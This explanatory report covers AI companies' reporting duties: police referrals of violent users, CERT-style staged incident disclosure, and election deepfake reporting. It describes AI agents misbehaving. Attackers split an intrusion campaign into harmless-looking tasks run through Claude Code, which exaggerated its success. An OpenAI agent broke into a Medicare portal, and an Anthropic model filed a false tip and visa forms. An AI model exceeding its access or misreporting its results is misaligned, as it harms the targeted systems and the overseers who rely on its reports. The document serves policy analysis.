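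Police can also approach the company first. OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests allows it to release a user's data in an emergency if it believes in good faith that the data is necessary to prevent someone's death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026. This route works only when the police already suspect someone, so it would not have helped in June 2025, when OpenAI had the conversations but the police did not know to ask for them.

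OpenAI has published one count of its referrals, reporting more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company did not break this down by country or type of threat, or state how many referrals turned out to concern a real danger. Without that last number, people outside the company can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

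### The false-alarm calculation

The following assumptions are invented, but they show how low precision can fall for a chatbot with a very large audience:

- 1.2 billion people use the chatbot each week.
- One user in 10 million is planning violence, which makes 120 people.
- The detector flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else.
- Human review keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 99% of the false ones.

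| Stage | Users planning violence | Other users | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | about 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 108 | about 120,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Referred after review | about 97 | about 1,200 | about 1 in 13 |

The company would refer about 1,300 people a week and still miss 23 of the 120, even though both stages perform well in this example. The detector wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000, but there are more than a billion innocent users.

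Fewer false flags would help much more than a better catch rate. If the detector caught 99% of the people planning violence instead of 90%, the company would refer about ten more of them each week. If it wrongly flagged 0.001% of other users instead of 0.01%, the false referrals would fall from 1,200 to 120, and nearly half of all referrals would be correct.

Review also takes a lot of work. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 120,000 flags, the company would need about 250 full-time reviewers. It could not have a dozen employees debate every case, as OpenAI's did over the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. Review may remove fewer than the assumed 99% of false flags, because the innocent conversations that the detector flags are the ones that most resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI's staff disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge account even after reading it.

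The least certain assumption is how many users are planning violence. About 45% of referrals would be correct if the true rate were ten times higher, and fewer than 1% if it were ten times lower. A company could estimate the rate only if the police told it what happened to the people it referred.

OpenAI makes about 15 referrals a week to the police, far fewer than the 1,300 in the example. Even if all of them were false alarms, they would be unlikely to overwhelm the police. But if 120 users a week were planning violence, 15 referrals could cover at most one in eight of them. This comparison is rough because the same person may plan for months, but it suggests that OpenAI could lower its threshold for reporting somewhat before the volume became unmanageable.

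If 1% of the users in the example lived in Canada, Canadian police would get about 13 referrals a week, of which one would be correct. A national police force could look into that many. But over a year, more than 600 innocent Canadians would come to the attention of the police because of something they typed.

Police records could help sort the referrals. Suppose officers have a record of recent violence or a weapons concern for half of the people who are planning violence, but for only 2% of the others. Checking all 1,300 names would produce a priority list of about 49 people planning violence and 24 who are not. The share of people planning violence would rise from one in 13 among the referrals to two in three on the list, though the list would miss half of them. Neither the company nor the police could produce this list alone. This is the best argument for referring users before the company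 is sure about them, and it applies directly to Tumbler Ridge. The drawback is that officers must look up 1,200 innocent people each week.

### The case for a legal duty

OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the account, and it would have broken no American law either, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communication providers from giving the content of customers' messages to the government. It makes an exception if a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". Canadian privacy law has a similar exception. Both exceptions allow a company to report but do not require it to.

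The American exception may partly explain why OpenAI's criteria stress imminence. A company that uses the exception to report a worrying user who shows no sign of acting soon risks disclosing private messages unlawfully. Lawmakers who want earlier reports would therefore have to widen the exception as well as create a duty to report.

The main argument for a duty to report is that companies should not set their own standard for a decision that affects other people's lives. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, notes that banks must report suspected money laundering and that health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable duty, and Giansante argues that they will tend not to act while they face no consequences for wrong decisions. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in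 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. However, the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge already threaten OpenAI with consequences for failing to report. A clear legal standard might be fairer to both sides than having juries decide after a disaster what the company should have done.

The best-known duty of this kind comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may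 mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

Like a therapist, a chatbot company may be the only one to hear about a danger. But a therapist meets the patient, can ask further questions and is trained to judge the answers. A company's reviewer usually has only text, and may not know the user's real name. The duty to warn also works best when there is an identifiable victim. OpenAI's new criteria are partly meant for users who never name a target. O'Leary's statement that the company would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account suggests that its user may not have named one, so a duty copied from *Tarasoff* might not have covered the case.

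Van Dort proposes a different system, based on the tipline to which American companies must report child sexual abuse material. Companies would report serious threats to a central tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. This would take the final decision away from companies with commercial interests and give one body experience of cases from many companies. It could also help small police forces, which may never have assessed a chatbot conversation.

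The details of a reporting duty matter, though. Van Dort suggests that companies could be required to report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat. In the example above, that would send 120,000 reports a week to the tipline, nearly all of them about innocent people. Requiring reports only after human review would cut the number to 1,300. Van Dort accepts that a duty might not resolve unclear cases such as Tumbler Ridge. The child-protection law does not require companies to search for anything, and if a new duty worked the same way, a company could reduce its legal exposure by looking for threats less carefully.

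Van Dort notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to promptly inform the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. Lawmakers wrote that rule with services such as social networks in mind, so it may not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and major chatbots. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could cause death or serious injury, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

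The bill's chatbot rules do not require companies to report users to the police. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a company to give the commission a digital safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. The company would also have to report how many notifications it made, to which police forces and in what circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by stating that it has none.

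These disclosures would still be useful because the commission could compare several companies and ask why one reports far more than another. OpenAI's single worldwide figure of more than 200 referrals does not allow that comparison. The public would see less, because the published plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything that could harm an investigation. The bill also does not require disclosure of what the police found, so the commission would learn how many reports a company made but not how many were right.

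The bill could lead to stronger rules later. The commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Another clause lets the government make regulations on how chatbots must respond to users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Those regulations could arguably include a duty to notify the police.

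Employees could also make confidential submissions to the commission about how a company complies with the law. This would probably not help someone in the position of the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police. Without a duty to refer users, a company that decided not to refer one would probably not be breaking the law, and a regulator is the wrong place to send an urgent warning.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June, though it fell short of what the province had sought, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences together with the bill would be enough. But his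 argument mainly concerns chatbots that encourage violence, and a company can fail to report a user even if its chatbot refused every dangerous request.

In early December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. MediaPolicy.ca expects most of the debate to be about age limits for social media and the definition of hate speech, so a duty to notify the police may get little attention.

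### Objections and replies

Opponents worry that companies will give the police private conversations that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. In The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against the bill, argues this and adds that large fines will push companies to report harmless users to be safe. DLA Piper (2026) puts the bill's administrative penalties at up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

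Neilson overstates what the bill requires. It directs the user to a crisis service but does not require the company to send anyone the conversation or notify the police, so the company cannot be fined for failing to do so. But a company worried about fines may think the law requires more than it does, and the objection would be much stronger against a law that did require companies to notify the police. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) already lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill affects. If a law required a company to hand over conversations, a court might see the company as acting for the state.

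A company could limit the intrusion by sending the police only the user's identity and the passages that caused concern. The police could ask a court for the rest. A wrongly reported user would still have little protection. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban but describes no way to challenge a referral, and users who never hear about a referral cannot correct it.

A police visit can also do harm. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it considers the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes to people and their families. Van Dort warns that officers who arrive unexpectedly may frighten someone and escalate the situation. This is a serious risk for people in a mental-health crisis, who are probably over-represented among users who type alarming things. But police don't have to respond to a referral with a visit. They can first check their records, speak to a relative or send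 a mental-health worker. The harm from false referrals therefore depends heavily on how the police respond, and a company has reason to be more cautious where they usually send armed officers.

Finally, people may stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police could read what they write. Some would lose a place to talk about violent thoughts they would never act on, and chatbots could no longer steer them towards help. People who are planning an attack might switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see their conversations. If a quarter of the planners in the earlier example did so, the company would refer about 73 of the 120 instead of 97. These effects are plausible, but their size is unknown. OpenAI already scans conversations and says publicly that it reports some users, so a legal duty to report would change users' privacy less than it would if companies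 did not monitor conversations.

A narrower duty would meet some of these objections. The law could require a referral only when a company's own trained investigators conclude that a user poses a credible threat of serious violence, and could bar executives from overruling them. This would keep the number of reports low and give business considerations less influence on the decision. A company might still employ fewer investigators or pressure them not to find threats, so a regulator would need to inspect a sample of the cases they closed. OpenAI and the plaintiffs dispute whether its investigators found a credible threat in June 2025. If they did, this duty would have required OpenAI to call the police eight months before the attack.

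## How fast to report: lessons from computer emergency response teams

When an AI agent breaks into a government website, the people who run the site need to know which flaw it used, and so does anyone else whose system has it. Since 1988, computer emergency response teams (CERTs) have received reports of security flaws and attacks, coordinated the response and passed on what others need to know. Their methods suggest when an AI company should send its first notice and to whom. AI companies made mistakes about both in 2026.

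### What a CERT does

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. Within hours, a friend of Morris's posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the message took more than a day to get through. Teams at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere worked out fixes and telephoned the people they knew. Many sites had disconnected from the network and could not receive fixes by email.

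Later that month DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University as a permanent point of contact. Other countries and many large companies then created their own teams. EU law requires every member state to have at least one, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, fills this role in the United States.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that hospitals use to schedule operations. A CERT would typically handle the report in four steps:

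1. **Intake.** Staff log the report, judge how urgent it is and give the researcher a secure way to send details.
2. **Confirmation.** They reproduce the flaw on a test machine or find someone who can.
3. **Coordination.** They contact the software's maker and any other company whose products contain the same code, and agree on a date for publication.
4. **Publication.** On that date the maker releases a fix and the CERT publishes an advisory. The flaw gets a standard identifier, a CVE number, so that everybody knows they are discussing the same one.

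The third step is often the hardest for an outsider. A software company may ignore an email from a stranger, but it will probably read one from a national CERT. AI companies have the same problem when they need to warn an agency that has never dealt with them.

### Keeping a flaw secret until there is a fix

In this process, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and withholds the details from the public until there is a fix or a deadline passes. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If the maker meets that deadline, the team allows another 30 days for users to install the fix. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then protects users much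 less.

The deadlines put pressure on makers who might otherwise put off a difficult repair. PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, had a serious memory flaw that its developers first noticed in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security team considered several repairs, each with drawbacks, and could not agree on one, so work stalled and restarted for months. No outsider had set a deadline. One might have helped, but the team was also short of staff and knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw. In August 2026 researchers showed that a stranger could use the flaw to run code on a web server, and the team then released a fix in ten weeks.

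While a flaw is secret, everyone who handles the report has to know with whom they may share it. For this, CERTs use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of response teams. The sender chooses the label.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
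| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other security teams, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention and have no legal force of their own. A recipient who ignores one mainly risks hearing less in future.

An AI company could use several labels for one incident. If its agent broke into an agency's server, the company could send the agency the full logs under AMBER+STRICT, describe the technique to other developers under GREEN, and later publish a short account under CLEAR. The agency would not have to wait for the logs while the company decided what to tell the public.

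### Reporting in stages

A company under attack knows least in the first few hours, when a warning can do the most good. Cyber law deals with this conflict between speed and accuracy by requiring more than one report. NIS2, an EU law that covers energy, hospitals, cloud computing and other important sectors, requires three after a significant incident:

- **Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it**, an early warning that states whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
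- **Within 72 hours**, a notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact, along with any technical traces of the attack.
- **Within a month of that notification**, a final report on the likely cause, the damage and the company's response.

The authority must in turn reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, giving initial feedback and, if the company asks, practical advice. California's SB 53 sets no comparable deadline for the state to answer an AI developer.

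The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines to makers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under CIRCIA, the American equivalent for critical infrastructure, a company must report within 72 hours after it reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred, and within 24 hours after it pays a ransom. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but CISA hasn't issued the final rule yet, and companies don't have to comply until it does.

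A hypothetical example shows how these deadlines fit together. A company makes remote-access software for hospitals and also runs it as a cloud service. On a Monday morning, its engineers find that intruders are getting in through the software.

| Time | What the company knows | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Intruders are inside the cloud service and at least one hospital | Nothing yet, but the deadlines start to run |
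| Tuesday, 09:00 | The attack is deliberate, affects three countries and probably uses an unknown flaw | Early warnings under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Which flaw it is, roughly how many customers are affected and which internet addresses the intruders used | Fuller notifications under both laws, a CIRCIA report once that rule applies, and a stopgap for customers |
| Day 10 | A fix works | The fix and a public advisory |
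| Day 24 | How the flaw arose and how the intruders used it | Final report under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Day 33 | The likely cause and the full damage | Final report under NIS2 |

The company might suspect the wrong part of its software on Tuesday and correct itself on Thursday. That does little harm, because the recipient expects an early warning to be incomplete. If companies had to file only one report, lawmakers would have to choose between a fast one full of guesses and an accurate one that arrives after the attack is over. Among the frontier-AI rules, the EU's Code of Practice also calls for reports in stages, while California requires a single report that the developer can amend.

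Staged reporting takes up the time of people who are also trying to stop the attack, so the early warning should require very little information. Requiring the root cause on the first day would either delay the warning or encourage the company to make one up.

A company could also try to delay its report by arguing that it was not yet "aware" of an incident. European data-protection regulators, who apply a 72-hour deadline to breaches of personal data, count a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. They allow a short investigation to reach that point, but they do not let the company wait until it understands everything. In the Australian case below, OpenAI waited roughly that long.

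### Reporting the same incident several times

The company in the example has to notify more parties than the table shows. If the intruders reached patients' records, EU data-protection law requires a report to another regulator within 72 hours. If the company's shares trade in the United States, it may also have to notify investors. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber-incidents, administered by 22 agencies.

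Reporting the same incident to two regulators takes extra time and can make an honest company look evasive. Its estimate of the damage may change between reports, so the regulators receive different numbers. Each form may also define an incident differently, and the company has to work out which definitions the event meets while the facts are still changing.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company files once on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the report reaches both ENISA and a national CERT. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar single entry point for five other laws, including NIS2 and the data-protection rules. A company would submit its information once, and the system would send each authority the parts it needed. The Commission also proposed to extend the deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours. In the US, CIRCIA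 lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has already sent a substantially similar one to an agency that has an agreement with CISA.

The AI Act was not among the five laws in the proposal, so a developer whose agent broke into a European hospital would still report to the AI Office separately. A single entry point would also be an obvious target for spies, because it would hold details of ongoing attacks on many companies. An outage could delay reports under all five laws.

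### How Anthropic reported an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. They had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its success, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

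Over the ten days it spent mapping the operation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it noticed the activity. This is broadly the order a CERT would follow. The victims could look for intruders while Anthropic was still working out who was responsible.

Anthropic did not publish when it notified each organisation, so outsiders cannot tell how long the longest wait was. Security researchers complained that the public report contained no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could search for in their own logs. Anthropic may have shared these privately, which would be reasonable if publishing them would have helped the attackers hide. If it did not share them, organisations outside the original 30 gained little from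 the disclosure beyond a general warning.

In this case Anthropic was reporting someone else's misconduct, which made the company look vigilant. The 2026 incidents involved the companies' own agents, so reporting them meant admitting a failure.

### Late and misdirected notices in 2026

The table divides the delay in three of these incidents into the intervals from the start of this reference.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to report | Report to action |
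|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 5 days to confirm the flaw, 12 to contact OpenAI |
| Anthropic model and the Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | At most 3 days |
| Anthropic model and the visa forms | Probably over two months for the first ones | Unclear | No urgent action needed |

All three intervals went wrong in the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, and took public and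 non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, explaining how the agent had got in and what it had read. It reported no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and offered a briefing. A company following NIS2's timetable would have sent an early warning by 13 August and most of those details by 15 August. The delay mattered because the flaw was apparently still open and Services Australia had not heard of it. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those four weeks.

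OpenAI also made a poor choice of address, sending the email to an inbox for security tips from the public rather than to Services Australia's security operations centre, which works around the clock. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it in a daily sweep at 2.12 pm the next day, 35 and a half hours later. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which made the email resemble the many reports from outsiders who think they have found a flaw. Four days after it arrived, the agency's security chief was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", although an intruder had already used it. If OpenAI had filled in a form with a question about whether anyone had exploited the flaw, staff might have given the report higher priority.

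The agency was also slow after that. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, the same day. It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by The Guardian. OpenAI had offered a briefing 12 days earlier. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard nine days after the email. If OpenAI had also contacted the Directorate on 10 September, someone with the authority to press the agency to act would have known from the start.

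The main failure in the Philadelphia case was detection, which even a 24-hour reporting deadline would not have sped up. A company could instead keep a separate list of every form its agents submit to outside websites and have someone check it each day. The list would be far shorter than the agents' full transcripts, and daily checks matter because a false tip is most dangerous in its first days, when a detective might act on it.

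Detection also seems to have failed with the visa forms, which Hoefer notes the model filed in both May and August. If Anthropic had noticed the first ones, it would presumably have stopped the model from filing more, so it probably missed them for at least two months. It is harder to judge how quickly Anthropic reported the forms, because that depends on when it found them. The late notice probably did little damage, since the department processed none of the applications, but a safeguard that failed in May was apparently still failing in August.

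### What a wide circle of recipients can cost

The Medicare email reached too few people who could act on it. The PHP flaws show the opposite problem, that a report can reach people who would misuse it. On 11 August 2026, Calif, a security firm auditing PHP, reported that an attacker could exploit the old memory flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The companies involved wanted to keep the findings secret until a fix was ready, because AI models can now quickly turn news of a flaw into a working attack (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*).

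But the fix also had to reach web hosts and software distributors before the announcement, so they could protect their customers at once. Close to 100 companies were working under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). They had agreed to wait until Thursday 22 October.

News of the flaws leaked on the Tuesday, through several people at once. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous forum post, screenshots that spread on social media, and a security company that publicly confirmed the flaws and gave their CVE numbers. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). A forum user who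 broke the embargo later said they had not known about the restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). A Traffic Light label can prevent that kind of mistake only if people pass it on with the news.

The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten recipients, 26% for 30 and 63% for 100. The 1% is an invented figure, but the calculation shows that an embargo among 100 careful companies can still be more likely to fail than not.

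PHP's developers moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, published its fixed version at 07:41 that morning. Attackers could then find the flaw by comparing the fixed version with the old one, while most other users were still waiting for the patch.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision. He said the company had found the same flaw on 16 October with an AI model and a basic prompt, after a researcher hinted that something was coming in PHP. He also said that several security companies had seen attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release then. Adermann replied that people had only been probing for the flaw, and that Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. Barnes sides with Adermann and points out that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that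 ended at the first probe would never last.

Lorenc had some reason to worry, though. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix and three days before the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so somebody outside the group may already have known about them. But even if Lorenc was right about the danger, the early release mainly helped those who used Chainguard's version, and it gained them only about six hours. The other distributors had no chance to prepare. The group would have done better to agree in advance on who could end the embargo and what evidence that person needed.

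The leak also led to bad advice for defenders. Daubois explains that the most widely shared stopgap was to switch off a setting connected with file uploads, but that setting mattered only for the less publicised of the two flaws. None of the articles Daubois read mentioned the first measure in PHP's own advisory on the main flaw. Administrators could follow the popular advice and wrongly believe they were safe. Rather than take that risk, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

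Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, still considers the disclosure a success, because the embargo largely held and no wave of mass break-ins followed. That seems fair for the ten weeks as a whole, because large web hosts had time to prepare and the technical details mostly stayed secret until the last two days. But Whittaker also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Two teams found the cause on the same day in August and Chainguard found it again in October, so a long embargo offers less protection than it did when few people could find such flaws. A shorter embargo would have been difficult here, because the fix changed 390 files.

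An AI company reporting what its agent did usually needs to tell far fewer people. Only Services Australia could repair the Medicare portal, so OpenAI needed to send the full details only to the agency's security team and perhaps to the Australian Signals Directorate. Other AI developers could have learned about the agent's behaviour later, without the details of the flaw. If an agent exploits a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, more people have to know before the public does. The company should then give the details to the software's maker and a CERT, which are better placed to decide who needs the fix before it is announced.

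## Reporting deceptive AI content during elections

A report about a fake election recording is of little use after people have voted, whereas a software flaw can stay secret for weeks while its maker prepares a fix. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip spread online in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss buying votes. He called it a fake, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced it. Nobody can tell whether the clip changed the result, but his denial was hard to publicise because the country was already in the quiet period before the vote, when the media must not carry campaign news.

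The facts in an election report are also unusually local, because the United States has almost 10,000 state and local election offices with differing procedures. The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) describes a widely copied Facebook post from October 2020 that gave voters advice about marks on ballots that did not apply everywhere. A platform's moderators could hardly know where the advice was wrong without help from local officials such as county clerks.

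The officials who know the facts may also want one side to win. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that the governing party, Fidesz, made extensive use of AI-generated content. If the government had had a priority line to the platforms, it could have reported its opponents' fakes while its own party kept making them. Officials may also report criticism of themselves. *How a Government Agency You've Never Heard of Censored Everyday Americans*, an article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, describes one such complaint. The elections office of Loudoun County, Virginia, flagged an unedited video of a county official because it saw the post as part of a campaign to discredit that official, and the complaint was passed on to Twitter.

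### Who reports to whom

During elections, officials tell platforms about false posts, platforms and AI companies tell officials about organised deception, and members of the public send tips to officials or companies. Researchers and fact-checkers often act as intermediaries.

| Channel | Who sends reports | Who receives them | Can the sender force removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US forwarding, 2018 and 2020 | Election officials, through federal staff or a non-profit | Platforms | No |
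| Election Integrity Partnership, 2020 | Researchers, officials and civic groups | Platforms and officials | No |
| EU rapid response system, since 2024 | Fact-checkers and civil society groups | Platforms | No |
| India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, since 2024 | The public | Fact-checkers | No |
| Brazil's electoral court, under its 2022 rules | The court | Platforms | Yes, with hourly fines |
| AI companies' threat reports | AI companies | The public, other companies and governments | No |

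### Forwarding complaints in the United States

In 2018 and 2020, CISA staff forwarded election officials' complaints to social media companies, a practice known as switchboarding. A clerk who saw a post with the wrong voting date could report it through CISA without knowing anyone at Facebook. In its messages, CISA typically promised not to reward or punish a company for how it used the information, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

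For the 2020 election, officials could send all their complaints to a single address at the EI-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for election offices. The non-profit Center for Internet Security, which ran the EI-ISAC, passed the complaints on to the platforms. According to its *After Action Report* (2021), CISA and the national associations of state election officials helped to develop this channel.

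Under its reporting threshold, a post had to be about the official's own jurisdiction, concern the running or security of the election, and be false, according to *'When in doubt, report it!'*, a Washington Examiner article about Washington State's efforts. The headline's advice is much looser than that test. The Election Integrity Partnership found that the Center's reports were unusually likely to concern Washington, although it was not a swing state. Washington's officials may have reported too much, but officials elsewhere may equally have reported too little, since some states sent few or no complaints.

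It is unclear when CISA stopped forwarding complaints. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, testified that the agency had forwarded them in 2018 and 2020 but no longer did. The House Judiciary Committee (2023) then cited messages from February 2021 in which CISA officials flagged content for Facebook. The Supreme Court wrote that the agency forwarded complaints until mid-2022, but a CISA spokesperson told CyberScoop that it had not done so for the 2022 elections. A public log of the messages would have shown when the forwarding stopped.

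### The Election Integrity Partnership

Four research organisations, led by groups at Stanford and the University of Washington, formed the partnership 100 days before the 2020 election. Its staff of 120 opened a ticket, or case file, for each suspicious post or rumour. A ticket went through three stages:

1. An analyst archived the content, looked for an existing fact-check and rated its urgency.
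2. A more senior analyst traced where the claim came from and how far it had spread, and looked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement.
3. A manager decided whether to alert a platform, an election official or the public.

Platform employees had access to the same system and could reply in the ticket. Analysts were supposed to alert a platform only if the content seemed to break the platform's published rules.

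The partnership handled 639 relevant tickets. It logged 269 in the 60 days up to 1 November and 240 in the next three days, so the daily rate rose about 18-fold. A channel staffed for an average week would have failed when voters most needed it. The partnership extended its working day from 12 hours to as many as 20, and platforms often replied within minutes on election day.

TikTok replied to 90% of the tickets it received, Google to 89%, Twitter to 84% and Facebook to 76%. A reply meant only that the company was looking into the matter. When the partnership checked 4,832 links in December, platforms had labelled 21%, put 1% behind a warning and apparently removed 13%. They had taken no visible action on the other 65%.

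These figures are rough. The partnership's software could not tell whether a platform or the user had deleted a post, so the true removal rate may be lower. It also could not detect whether a platform had quietly shown a post to fewer people. Nor do the figures show whether a platform that labels a third of the posts reported to it is exercising good judgement or ignoring good reports. That would require checking a sample of the reports against the facts, but analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of tickets, partly because some claims could not be verified quickly.

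About 79% of tickets came from the partnership's own analysts and 16% from the Center for Internet Security, mostly on behalf of election officials. The official complaints covered some things that outsiders could easily miss. For example, they accounted for half of the tickets about fake official accounts. One concerned an email to Arizona voters that impersonated a federal election agency and led to a fake voting website that asked for Social Security numbers.

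### The EU's rapid response system

The EU's rapid response system avoids the problem of partisan officials by not letting any public authority flag content, including the European Commission, which provides logistical support. The system is part of a voluntary code on disinformation that platforms, fact-checkers and civil society groups have signed. It opens four weeks before a vote and closes one week after, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *Elections*. Platforms judge each report by their own rules and don't have to act.

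Signatories first used it for the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers that took part, counted 18 notifications before the vote, and the platforms answered all of them. They removed or banned at least some of the content in 12 cases, added labels in three and found no violation in the other three. X had withdrawn from the code in 2023, so EDMO contacted it separately about four cases and heard back about two.

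EDMO considered the number of removals a problem. It prefers labels that give voters more information, because an unexplained removal can make the person who posted a falsehood look like a martyr. It also pointed out that no major incident occurred in the final days, so the system had not yet been tested under the most difficult conditions.

Romania's 2024 elections were a harder test a few months later. The Code of Practice on Disinformation's *Romania Elections 2024* records that signatories activated the system for them. In December the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate who had come first. Any reports members made through the system did not stop the campaign in time. A channel for individual reports can easily miss a campaign made up of thousands of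 posts that each look like ordinary support.

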